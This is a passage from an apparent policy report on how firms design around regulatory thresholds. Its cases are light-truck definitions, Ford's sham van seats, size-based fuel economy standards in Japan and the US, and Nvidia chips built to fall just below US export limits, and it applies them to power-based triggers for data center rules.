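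If the final rule keeps the 2028 start, the 1977 approach will have lasted about fifty years, including some seventeen after NHTSA first considered changing it. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* reports that environmental groups are preparing to challenge the rule, and litigation could delay the change further.

### Ford's disposable seats

Customs officials acted much faster when Ford changed a van to get a lower duty. In 2009 Ford began importing the Transit Connect from Turkey. Ford sold the van as a passenger wagon and as a two-seat cargo van, but it imported both versions with rear seats and declared the cargo vans as passenger vehicles.

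The appeals court's opinion, *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (Wallach, 2019), describes how Ford then converted vans to carry cargo. Ford built each van to order, so it already knew which ones customers wanted as cargo vans. Before those vans left the port, workers unbolted the rear seats and seat belts, covered the footwell with a steel panel and laid a cargo mat. In some vans they also replaced the side windows with solid panels. Customs found that it took less than a minute to remove the seats and less than five to install the new floor. Ford recycled or threw away the seats.

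Ford made the vans' rear seats cheaper because nobody was going to use them. The first vans had rear seats much like the wagon's. During the 2010 model year, Ford removed the headrests and the folding mechanism. The next version had a cheaper cover, only three of the original seven wires in the seatback and no paint on the visible metal. Ford considered taping the windows in place to make them easier to remove, but decided against it. In a filing quoted in a government brief, *Government Response* (2019), Ford said that the seats were there to obtain favorable tariff treatment.

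Customs opened an investigation in February 2012 and ruled against Ford in January 2013. The ruling, *HQ H220856* (2013), records Ford's argument that officials should classify the vans as they arrived, with rear seats and windows. The trial court agreed with Ford in 2017. It reasoned that the rear seats counted as seats even though they were cheap, that removing them later did not matter, and that Ford had engaged in legitimate "tariff engineering," or designing a product to qualify for a lower duty.

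The appeals court reversed that decision in June 2019. The lower duty applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons," and the court held that this phrase makes the intended use relevant. The van's basic structure supported Ford's case, because it shared a chassis with the Ford Focus and had side doors with windows, but the bare metal floor in the rear and the lack of vents, speakers and side airbags there supported the government's. Ford had also advertised and delivered the vans as cargo vehicles, and its own research had found little appeal for personal use. The court called the seats "sham rear seats." It accepted that officials must classify goods as they arrive, but allowed them to consider what the maker planned beforehand.

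The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) and the National Association of Manufacturers supported a rehearing, which the court refused that October. They argued that the decision upset settled principles and made duties uncertain. They had a point, since two courts had reached opposite conclusions from the same undisputed facts.

In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's penalty claims. The case covered hundreds of thousands of vans imported between April 2009 and March 2013, and the government also accused Ford of understating their value, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty Claims*. Ford disputed the government's account and admitted no liability, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024). Ford had faced possible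 penalties of $652 million to $1.3 billion, according to Ford Authority's *Ford Transit Connect Importation Scheme Will Cost Ford $365M* (2024).

If there were at least 200,000 vans, the settlement cost Ford at most about $1,800 per van. The lower duty rate would have saved $3,375 on a $15,000 van. Whether Ford saved money overall depends on how much of the unpaid duty it also had to pay.

Customs was able to rule against Ford less than four years after the first imports because the tariff category already referred to the vehicle's purpose, so officials could apply it to a new design without changing the rule. NHTSA's tests mostly checked specific features and measurements, so a vehicle that met them was a truck even if its maker had adjusted it to meet them. The Moratorium Act's use test, like the exemption in S. 5848, is closer to the customs category, and owners would find it similarly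 hard to know in advance whether the test covered them.

### What made a test cheap to satisfy

The cheapest changes involved parts the vehicle did not need. A cargo van works just as well without a rear seat, so Ford could fit a poor one for the voyage and then scrap it. Changing the approach angle was expensive because it affected the shape of the whole front end and the vehicle's daily fuel use. A trigger is therefore harder to design around if it depends on something the product needs to do its job well.

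Carmakers wanted their vehicles to count as light trucks, and a choice of tests also made this cheaper. They could pick the easiest function test or skip the hardest off-road measurement. Owners of data centers will usually want to stay outside a restrictive definition, so they get a similar choice when the definition requires several conditions at once, because they only have to avoid one of them. Under the Moratorium Act's physical test, for example, an owner could change either the site's power or its racks and cooling, whichever cost less.

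Tests that rely on a company's own ratings can also be easy to satisfy. The 6,000-pound test uses a weight that the carmaker specifies, and a vehicle just below the threshold might need only modest changes to justify a higher figure. A company could similarly adjust a data center's rated capacity, which is one reason to count peak load as well, as the Moratorium Act does.

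## How weight and footprint standards changed the size of cars

Besides moving a car into the truck class, a carmaker can get an easier fuel economy target by making the car bigger. The United States, Europe, Japan and China have all set easier targets for larger or heavier vehicles. This is attribute-based regulation, in which a rule's strictness depends on a feature other than the one it targets. The Japanese rules use weight, and the American rules use footprint, which is wheelbase multiplied by track width, or roughly the area between the four wheels.

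*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) uses theory to predict the effects of rules such as weight and footprint standards, then measures the effects of Japan's weight-based standard.

### How an easier target rewards size

If the target gets easier as a car grows, each unit of size a carmaker adds makes compliance cheaper. The carmaker will keep adding size until the cost of one more unit, minus what buyers will pay for it, equals the saving on compliance.

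To put this in symbols, let *a* be the car's size and *e* its fuel economy. The rule requires *e* ≥ σ(*a*) + κ, where κ is a constant and σ(*a*) is the part of the target that depends on size. The slope of the target, σ′(*a*), is negative because larger cars have lower targets. *C* is the cost of making the car, *F* is its value to the buyer, and λ is what the carmaker would gain if the target for one car fell by one mile per gallon. An earlier version of the paper, Ito and Sallee (2014), derives a condition that can be written as:

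∂*C*/∂*a* − ∂*F*/∂*a* = −λσ′(*a*)

The left side is the cost of one more unit of size minus its value to the buyer, and the right side is the value of the relief. Under a flat target, which is the same for every car, the right side is zero, so carmakers choose the size at which one more unit costs what buyers think it is worth.

For example, suppose each extra square foot lowers the target by 0.6 miles per gallon, and each mile per gallon off the target is worth $450 per car to the carmaker. An extra square foot is then worth $270 in relief. Suppose buyers will also pay $1,200 for each extra square foot, and the cost of adding one starts at $1,200 and rises by $90 with each square foot added. The carmaker would add nothing under a flat target, but under the sloping target it adds 3 square feet. At that point the cost of adding another has reached $1,470, which equals the buyer's $1,200 plus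 the $270 in relief. The added size lowers the car's target by 1.8 miles per gallon, which is worth $810 to the carmaker, but it costs $405 more than buyers will pay for it.

Two of these numbers are realistic. Resources for the Future's *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production* estimates that, under the American rules of 2022, enlarging a vehicle from 45 to 55 square feet earned about $2,700 in regulatory credits, and that buyers valued the extra size at about $12,000. The $90 is invented. If the cost rose by $270 with each square foot instead, the carmaker would add only one square foot. The relief matters even more. Doubling it to $540 would double the added size and quadruple the waste, from $405 to $1,620 per car.

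### Steps and slopes

For decades Japan's fuel economy targets fell in steps as a car's weight rose. Under the standard that applied until 2008, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometers per liter (from about 31 to 25 miles per gallon) at 1,520 kilograms. Adding 20 kilograms to a 1,500-kilogram car was enough to qualify it for the lower target, but the same addition to a 1,530-kilogram car would gain nothing, because the next step was at 1,770. A stepped standard therefore produces bunching, with an unusually large number of cars at or just above each threshold.

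The American footprint targets follow a smooth line, so a carmaker gains a little from every extra inch and has no reason to stop at any particular size. Ito argues in an article for the University of Chicago that the incentive is otherwise the same. Bunching is easy to see and hard to explain in any other way, while a slight enlargement of every model looks just like a change in what buyers want.

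Japan has since moved to a smooth curve too. Its 2030 targets vary with weight up to 2,759 kilograms and are flat above that, according to *Japan 2030 Fuel Economy Standards* (2019) by the ICCT, a research group that studies clean transport. The curve gives carmakers no reason to bunch their cars at particular weights, but they still have a reason to add weight below 2,759 kilograms.

### What carmakers did in Japan

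Ito and Sallee used government data on every new vehicle on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. The data included between 1,100 and 1,700 versions each year, counting different engines and transmissions separately. Each version counted once, regardless of how many were sold.

To measure bunching, a researcher has to estimate how many versions of cars would weigh 1,520 kilograms if that weight were not a threshold. Ito and Sallee counted the versions in each 10-kilogram band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the thresholds. The height of the curve at a threshold is the expected number of versions, and any excess over that number is bunching.

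This first estimate is a little too high. The extra cars at a threshold would have been lighter without the rule, so the bands below it contain fewer cars than they otherwise would. Ito and Sallee corrected for this by raising the curve across the step below each threshold until the total under the curve matched the actual number of cars. The gap between the raised curve and the actual counts also shows roughly where the extra cars came from, and so how much weight they gained. Ito and Sallee assumed no car moved up more than one step, which keeps the estimate of added weight low.

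The table shows their results for five of the thresholds in force from 2001 to 2008. It leaves out kei cars, a Japanese class of very small cars, though these bunched too.

| Weight threshold | Target just below | Target at threshold | Actual versions ÷ expected versions | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 km/L | 16.0 km/L | 2.4 | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16.0 km/L | 13.0 km/L | 2.5 | 147 kg |
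| 1,520 kg | 13.0 km/L | 10.5 km/L | 3.8 | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 km/L | 8.9 km/L | 3.5 | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 km/L | 7.8 km/L | 8.5 | 121 kg |

At 1,520 kilograms, the curve implies about 100 versions over the eight years, but there were about 390. The ratio at 2,020 kilograms is higher mainly because so few cars would otherwise have been that heavy. The bunching appeared only in the 10-kilogram band at each threshold, so carmakers could evidently control weight closely.

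The best evidence that the rule caused the bunching comes from 2009, when Japan introduced a new standard with narrower steps. The threshold at 1,520 kilograms disappeared, a new one appeared at 1,540, and the clusters moved to the new thresholds. Buyers' preferences are an unlikely explanation, because they would have had to shift from 1,520 to 1,540 kilograms in the same year the rule changed.

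A subsidy that began the same year provided a second kind of evidence. Buyers received about $1,000, or $700 for a kei car, if the car met the new target for its weight. Ito and Sallee matched 675 car versions from 2008 with their 2012 equivalents. Most of the cars that came to qualify had gained both fuel economy and weight, and the added weight had lowered the target they had to meet.

The study found that carmakers had added weight to about 10 percent of vehicles, by an average of 110 kilograms, or roughly a tenth of a car's weight. That average is for the old standard, which had wider steps. Under the new standard, the estimates for ordinary cars ranged from 50 to 92 kilograms, though part of the drop follows from the assumption that cars move up by only one step.

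Because the study counted versions, not sales, the share of cars on the road could be higher or lower than 10 percent. Later work suggests that the heavier versions sold well. Nakamura and Nakayama used monthly data from 2005 to 2021 to estimate that cars adjusted to pass a weight threshold gained 31 percent in relative market share. They attribute the gain to compliance with the rule, which brought tax breaks for buyers, rather than to real improvements in efficiency.

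Ito puts the social cost of the added weight at $1 billion a year, counting only road deaths. A heavier car protects the people in it but is more dangerous to everyone else. In the 2014 version's calculation, an extra 1,000 pounds raises the chance that a car will be involved in a death over its lifetime by 0.09 percentage points, so an extra 110 kilograms (242 pounds) raises it by about 0.02 points. At $9.3 million per life, that is about $2,000 per car. Japan buys about 5 million new cars a year and the rule had made about 500,000 of them heavier, which gives $1 billion. The figure is only as reliable as the estimate of how dangerous extra weight is, and it leaves out the extra fuel that heavier cars burn.

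### Did footprint standards make American cars bigger?

Until about 2011, American passenger cars had a flat target of 27.5 miles per gallon. As the footprint standards took effect, Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, simulated how carmakers would respond. In their model, companies competing for buyers could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or give up some acceleration for better fuel economy. Nobody knew exactly how much buyers valued size and acceleration, so Whitefoot and Skerlos tried a wide range of assumptions.

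Vehicles grew in 20 of the 21 scenarios, according to Science & Enterprise. In the exception, buyers cared very little about size and a great deal about acceleration. In the others, average size rose by 2 to 32 percent, which lowered fuel economy by 1 to 4 miles per gallon and raised carbon dioxide emissions by 5 to 15 percent. The incentive to enlarge vehicles was stronger for light trucks than for cars.

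Actual growth has been near the bottom of that range. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tracked footprint since model year 2008, and EPA (2026) reports that the average had grown 5 percent by 2024. It was 49.5 square feet in 2011, fell to 48.8 in 2012 and reached 51.5 in 2021. It has changed little since. The average was 51.5 again in 2024, and the preliminary figure for 2025 is 51.8.

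Much of the increase came from buyers shifting to larger types of vehicles. EPA finds that every type has grown since 2008, but that this shift made the overall average grow more than any single type. In 2024 the average car had a footprint of 47.1 square feet and the average light truck 53.8. Trucks rose from 36 percent of production in 2012 to about two-thirds in 2024. If the mix of cars and trucks had stayed as it was in 2012, the 2024 average would have been about 49.5 square feet. The change in mix therefore accounts for about 2 of the 2.7 square feet added since 2012, and growth within the two classes for about 0.7. This split is approximate because a small crossover that moves into the truck class lowers the truck average even if its own size stays the same.

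When General Motors redesigned the Buick LaCrosse for 2017, it lengthened the wheelbase by 2.7 inches and widened the car by 1.2 inches. The larger car's fuel-economy target was 1.4 miles per gallon lower than the old body's would have been that year, according to Green Car Reports' *What's making cars bigger*. The article also cites an Automotive News count in which 21 of 25 models redesigned since 2012 had grown. The count has no comparison group, though, and models may well have grown at most redesigns before 2012 too.

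Jean (2015), in *Do Footprint-based CAFE Standards Make Car Models Bigger?*, tested whether models that the policy should have affected more grew more than others. Jean found some statistically significant evidence that they did, but only when assuming that the effect increases with market share. This evidence is much weaker than the Japanese evidence, partly because CAFE targets change smoothly with footprint, so there are no thresholds where models would cluster.

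Resources for the Future estimates that buyers would pay $12,000 for 10 extra square feet, more than four times the $2,700 in credits. It still considers several thousand dollars per vehicle enough to affect a carmaker's decisions. The credits were a new incentive, whereas Americans liked roomy cars before 2012 as well, and carmakers had presumably already built the size that buyers would pay for. Without the credits, they would have built larger cars than before only if tastes, incomes or costs had changed. The relative size of the two amounts therefore doesn't show that the standards caused about a fifth of the growth.

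Ito draws the stronger conclusion from Japan that the evidence makes it hard to attribute growth "purely" to demand. Demand could still be the larger cause. Judging by the American figures, the footprint standards probably explain a minority of the growth in average size, and their direct effect on the design of individual models can hardly have been more than a percent or two. But growth since 2012 could understate their effect, because carmakers might have met an equally strict flat target partly by shrinking their cars.

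Another disagreement is about how much a larger footprint reduces fuel economy. *Automobile technology and tradeoffs*, a study of models sold in the United States from 2005 to 2014, finds that larger footprints were associated with better fuel economy after controlling for other features, such as horsepower. If so, larger cars do not need an easier target for their size alone. In practice, though, it is hard to make a car much larger without also making it heavier.

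The next few years may help show how much the standards mattered. CAFE fines are now zero, and in February 2026 EPA abolished its separate greenhouse gas standards, which also had easier targets for larger vehicles. In the model, λ has fallen to about zero. If the standards were an important cause of growth in vehicle size, redesigned vehicles should start to shrink, or at least stop growing, unless carmakers expect a later government to restore the rules.

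### The case for size-based targets

Governments had reasons to choose these standards despite the incentive. A flat target is much harder for makers of large cars to meet. Ito and Sallee compare a Honda Accord with a 3.5-liter engine to a Volkswagen Jetta with a 2.5-liter one. The Accord would need a far larger improvement than the Jetta under a flat target, but about the same improvement under the footprint target. Spreading the cost more evenly is partly a matter of fairness, but it also saves money, because the last improvements to the Accord cost more than similar gains elsewhere.

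Credit trading can spread the cost of a standard across carmakers without rewarding size. Carmakers that beat a flat target can sell credits to those that miss it, so improvements happen where they cost least. In the model, a flat target is the best policy if trading is allowed; otherwise the target should vary somewhat with size. The Japanese simulations are consistent with this. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that the weight-based standard was more efficient than a flat standard without trading but twice as costly as a flat standard with trading. By this reasoning, ending trading between carmakers, as NHTSA proposed in December 2025, would strengthen the case for footprint-based targets.

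Safety was another reason. The Department of Transportation worried that carmakers would meet a flat target by selling smaller cars, which protect their occupants less well. But small cars are also less dangerous to others, so the effect on total deaths is unclear. Bento, Gillingham and Roth find in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion* that American fuel economy standards reduced deaths overall. The standards made cars' weights more unequal, which makes collisions more dangerous, but the fall in average weight more than made up for it. This weakens the argument that a rule has to protect large cars to save lives. Ito and Sallee also cite a study by Jacobsen that finds footprint-based standards roughly neutral for safety.

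If a target has to vary with some attribute of the car, footprint has an advantage over weight. Replacing steel with a lighter material reduces a car's fuel use, but under a weight-based standard it also makes the car's target stricter. Resources for the Future's *Research Questions for the Midterm CAFE Review* gives this as one argument for the American choice of footprint. ICCT's *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die* rejects some critics' suspicion that the real aim was to help Detroit, which makes the largest vehicles.

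### What carries over to data centers

A 20-megawatt threshold works like one of Japan's weight steps, except that firms want to be below it. A developer who planned a 21-megawatt site can avoid the rule by cutting 1 megawatt, while one who planned 100 megawatts would have to cut 80 or avoid the rule some other way. Bunching just below the threshold should therefore come mainly from sites that would otherwise have been slightly above it.

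Rules that exempt small firms are a closer parallel than car standards, and the evidence on them is mixed. Ito and Sallee cite a study that found livestock farms stayed small to avoid stricter federal rules. Another found that factories responded to the Clean Air Act by locating in counties with looser limits, but found no evidence that they changed their size. Data center developers can also build where limits are looser, at least when a rule is not national.

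Japanese regulators could measure fuel economy directly and used weight only to set how much of it they required, so added weight was purely a side effect. A data center's power, by contrast, is a proxy for its computing, so a developer who installs fewer chips to stay under a threshold is doing partly what the rule intended. Ito and Sallee acknowledge that regulating a secondary feature can make sense when regulators cannot target the harm itself.

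Bunching would also be harder to measure. The Japanese study covered over 1,100 versions a year, while Epoch AI's database has only 96 sites. Three or four sites just under a threshold could easily be a coincidence. A researcher would learn more from planning documents that show a site's size before and after a rule appeared.

Carmakers have to sell the same design to thousands of people, who notice if it is cramped or ugly, and they redesign each model only every few years. A data center usually has one owner and few customers, who care little how the building looks. The owner can plan each new site around the current rules, so data center designs could adapt faster than cars did and fit the rules more closely.

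Far more money is also at stake at each site than on each car. The carmaker in the example above came out $405 ahead per car. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power costs about $3.8 billion, so 1 percent of that would pay for $38 million of engineering and legal advice on how to avoid a rule. But a regulator with a few dozen large sites to watch can examine each one individually, as customs officials did with Ford's vans.

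## How chip designs followed export-control thresholds

The closest precedent for a hardware trigger on data centers is US export controls on chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of chips above certain technical limits, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below those limits.

### Supercomputer limits

Earlier American controls applied to whole computers. Sellers needed a license to export machines above a certain theoretical speed to China and many other countries, but ordinary computers kept reaching the limit. In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was too fast to export to dozens of countries without a license. The government raised the limit from 28 billion operations per second to 85 billion in January 2001, and to 190 billion a year later.

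The United States later began measuring its export-control limit in weighted teraflops (trillions of 64-bit operations per second, adjusted for the type of processor) and kept raising it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, raised it again in 2016. The limit was 70 weighted teraflops by the time of the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

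These increases in the limit were mostly a response to improvements in ordinary computers and had little to do with redesign. The controls were supposed to cover only the most powerful machines, but a fixed limit covered more ordinary ones every year.

In 2022 the government also adopted a legal definition of "supercomputer" based on physical density. According to KPMG, the threshold is 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing, or 200 of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is the volume of a room of about 4,000 square feet with a 10-foot ceiling, and roughly 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. Read literally, the definition would not cover the same chips if their owner spaced the racks far enough apart, though the longer cables would slow data exchange somewhat.

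### The 2022 rule, the A800 and the H800

The first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages from October 7, 2022. It covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second.

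Nvidia's A100 met both export-control conditions, one on processing performance and the other on interconnect speed. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by the bit length, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Since the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia had to change only one, and it chose the interconnect. The A800 was an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its interconnect cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the original chips' full speed for AI arithmetic.

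A slower interconnect can slow training, because thousands of chips must constantly share results. But engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that chips communicate less, or compute while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using custom communication code that partly made up for the slower links.

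In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned of chips that fell outside the first export-control rule but had "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The rule of October 2023 dropped interconnect bandwidth, as the National Law Review reports, and covered any chip that exceeded either a performance limit or a new density limit. The performance measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is close to the old one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as:

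TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the chip's data sheet. Multiplying that speed by the bit length of the operation gives total processing performance (TPP), which puts different number formats on the same scale. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 15,832 in both formats.

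Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon, or die, in square millimeters. Only silicon made with modern transistor designs counts, so a designer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon made with older designs. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

The density limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100 design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and four together would match an H100. But each would still have the H100's density of 19.4, because its area would have shrunk in proportion to its performance.

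The 2023 rule had two tiers. A data center chip fell into the upper tier, for which the government would normally refuse a license to China, if:

TPP ≥ 4,800, or (TPP ≥ 1,600 and density ≥ 5.92)

It fell into the lower tier, which required the exporter to notify the government and wait 25 days, if its density was below 5.92 and:

(2,400 ≤ TPP < 4,800 and density ≥ 1.6), or (TPP ≥ 1,600 and density ≥ 3.2)

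Gaming chips were exempt from both tiers if their TPP was below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this exemption to keep the rule from gradually covering more consumer products, as the supercomputer limits had. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, was already over the limit at about 5,300. Within three months Nvidia announced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

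### The H20

Nvidia designed three data center chips for China after the 2023 rule. The table compares them with the H100, using Nvidia's specifications and published die areas.

| Chip | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Well over both |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
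| L2 | 1,544 | 294 mm² | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Each of the three chips is within 4 percent of a limit. Three chips would normally be too few to show bunching, but the intention here is clear because *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes the H20 as specially designed to meet the export limits.

The H20 also shows how a designer can lower a chip's performance density. It uses the same die as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, and the unused silicon still counts as area. At the H100's density, a chip with the H20's performance would need only about 122 square millimeters. That smaller chip would be far over the density limit, and Nvidia would have needed a license to sell it to China. The H20's die is almost seven times as large, which takes it outside the rule.

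Enlarging a die lowers its performance density, but die size is limited. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimeters to stay below a density of 3.2, and standard manufacturing equipment can print a die of at most about 860 square millimeters. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need more than 3,000 square millimeters to get below 1.6. Its maker would have to join at least four very large dies in one package, which would be expensive because of the amount of advanced silicon required.

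### What the H20 kept

The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80. It also matches the H100's interconnect speed, because the rule no longer limited it.

Memory bandwidth is especially important in inference because a chip usually has to read all the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters, an H100 can read them all about 48 times per second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 can therefore generate a reply to a single user about 20 percent faster, despite having only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed.

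The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can then read the parameters once to produce every user's next token, but it has to do the arithmetic for each user separately. In this simplified example, an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and an H100 at nearly 300. The H20 produces more tokens than the H100 up to about 44 users, but at full capacity the H100 produces almost seven times as many.

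### Speed and sales

| Rule | Chip | When it became public | Time after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | A800 | November 2022 | 1 month |
| October 7, 2022 | H800 | March 2023 | 5 months |
| October 17, 2023 | H20 | November 2023 | Less than 1 month |

The A800's timing is slightly misleading because the government had already told Nvidia by letter in late August 2022 that the A100 and H100 needed licenses. Customers also couldn't order the H20 until around the start of February 2024, after it had become public. Even so, Nvidia responded in much less time than the years it takes to design a chip from scratch, because it modified designs it already had.

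The government also moved quickly, replacing the 2022 limits after a year, whereas the tests for light trucks lasted half a century. Companies had asked for more notice, but the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Chinese buyers still had time to buy the redesigned chips. By August 2023, four Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024.

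The H20 sold in larger numbers. Analysts estimated sales of about a million in 2024, and Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025. That month the government began requiring a license for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the government reversed the decision, according to Becher. A company that designs a product to fit a threshold therefore risks being left with unsold stock when the rule changes, particularly if few other customers want the product.

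### The rules in December 2026

The TPP and density limits still determine which chips need a license, but the government has changed how it handles applications. JD Supra reports that on December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls it six times as powerful as the H20. That is about right for TPP, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's.

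The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. Officials now consider applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They normally refuse applications for chips above either limit. Shipments of a chip to China also can't exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples.

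Some of these conditions make redesign harder. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes new chips made for China. Applicants also have to explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch.

According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1 percent below the limit. AMD launched the chip more than a year before the rule, and the rule names it as an example of a chip that qualifies, so the government fitted the threshold to the chip. A cluster of products just below a threshold is therefore weak evidence of redesign unless the products came after the rule.

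Few H200s have reached China. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that the number was very small, according to Quaggin (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under licenses for up to 100,000 chips each, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

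Two further rules affect chips that a Chinese company might rent or have made for it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that for years the government did not treat renting out computing power as an export. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send controlled chips to a data center if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. This limit, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), equals about 758 H100s, whose servers would draw only 1 megawatt. It applies to the chips' combined performance, so companies cannot avoid it by spreading the same performance over more controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*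 (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, so the rule also depends partly on how the chips are used.

The other rule applies to chip factories, which must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data center chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's February 2025 text, a factory could overcome the presumption with a data sheet from an approved designer or by showing that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some foreign designers. Transistors are harder to hide than performance because disabling part of a chip does not remove them. The H100 and H20 dies each have 80 billion transistors.

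### Did the redesigns defeat the rules?

The export rule largely failed in the case of the A800 and H800. Both chips kept their full arithmetic speed for AI and gave up some chip-to-chip bandwidth, which good engineering could partly make up for. Nvidia could comply at little cost, and Chinese companies could still train strong models.

The H20 is a better argument for the controls. It has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so a million H20s have the arithmetic capacity of about 150,000 H100s, less than a fifth of the capacity at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Matching one H100 takes almost seven H20s, which together draw nearly four times as much power. A buyer with enough money and electricity could still combine them. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip controls assume officials can prevent this but give them no way to do so. Still, the buyer would have to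 pay for the extra chips, power and networking, and the controls were largely meant to impose that cost.

The rule was less effective at limiting inference, because the same million H20s have more memory bandwidth than a million H100s. The stated aim in 2023 was mainly to limit the training of advanced models, and by that standard allowing a good inference chip was not a failure. But if the aim is to limit how much China can use AI, the rule left an important gap by not restricting memory bandwidth. The US government seems to have come to that view, since its 2025 restriction on the H20 referred to memory and interconnect bandwidth, and the 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth directly.

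Nvidia complied with the 2022 rule by changing how chips communicate in the H800. To comply with the 2023 rule, it had to give up most of the computing power in the H20. It is harder to say how much the controls slowed Chinese AI overall, partly because smuggled and rented chips made up some of the shortfall.

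## Power draw as a trigger

Several figures could count as a data center's power, and the choice among them matters most for sites near the threshold. A rule about chips can use the figures on a data sheet, because every chip of a given model is nearly identical, but data centers have no data sheet.

### Which figure counts

Consider an invented site designed to supply up to 24 megawatts, with a threshold of 20.

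| Figure | Value | Who has it | Over 20 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rating of all transformers, including spares | 48 MW | Owner, engineers, often building officials | Yes |
| Rated capacity of the site | 24 MW | Owner, engineers, often building officials | Yes |
| Contracted grid connection | 22 MW | Utility and owner | Yes |
| Peak facility load | 21 MW | Utility and owner, from meters | Yes |
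| Average facility load | 17 MW | Utility and owner, from meters | No |
| Peak IT load | 16 MW | Usually only the owner | No |

Adding up the capacities on a data center's transformer labels gives a high figure because it often counts the same capacity twice. Many sites have duplicate transformers so that one can fail without shutting down the computers. The contracted connection is the power the utility has agreed to supply, which may be more than the site needs so far or less than its equipment could carry.

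Peak load also depends on how long a peak must last to count. Utilities often bill large customers for their highest average draw over 15 or 30 minutes. A training cluster's draw can jump within seconds as thousands of chips start and stop together, so its highest momentary draw may be well above the billed peak. The text of the Moratorium Act from Senator Sanders's office does not specify how long a peak must last or whose rating counts.

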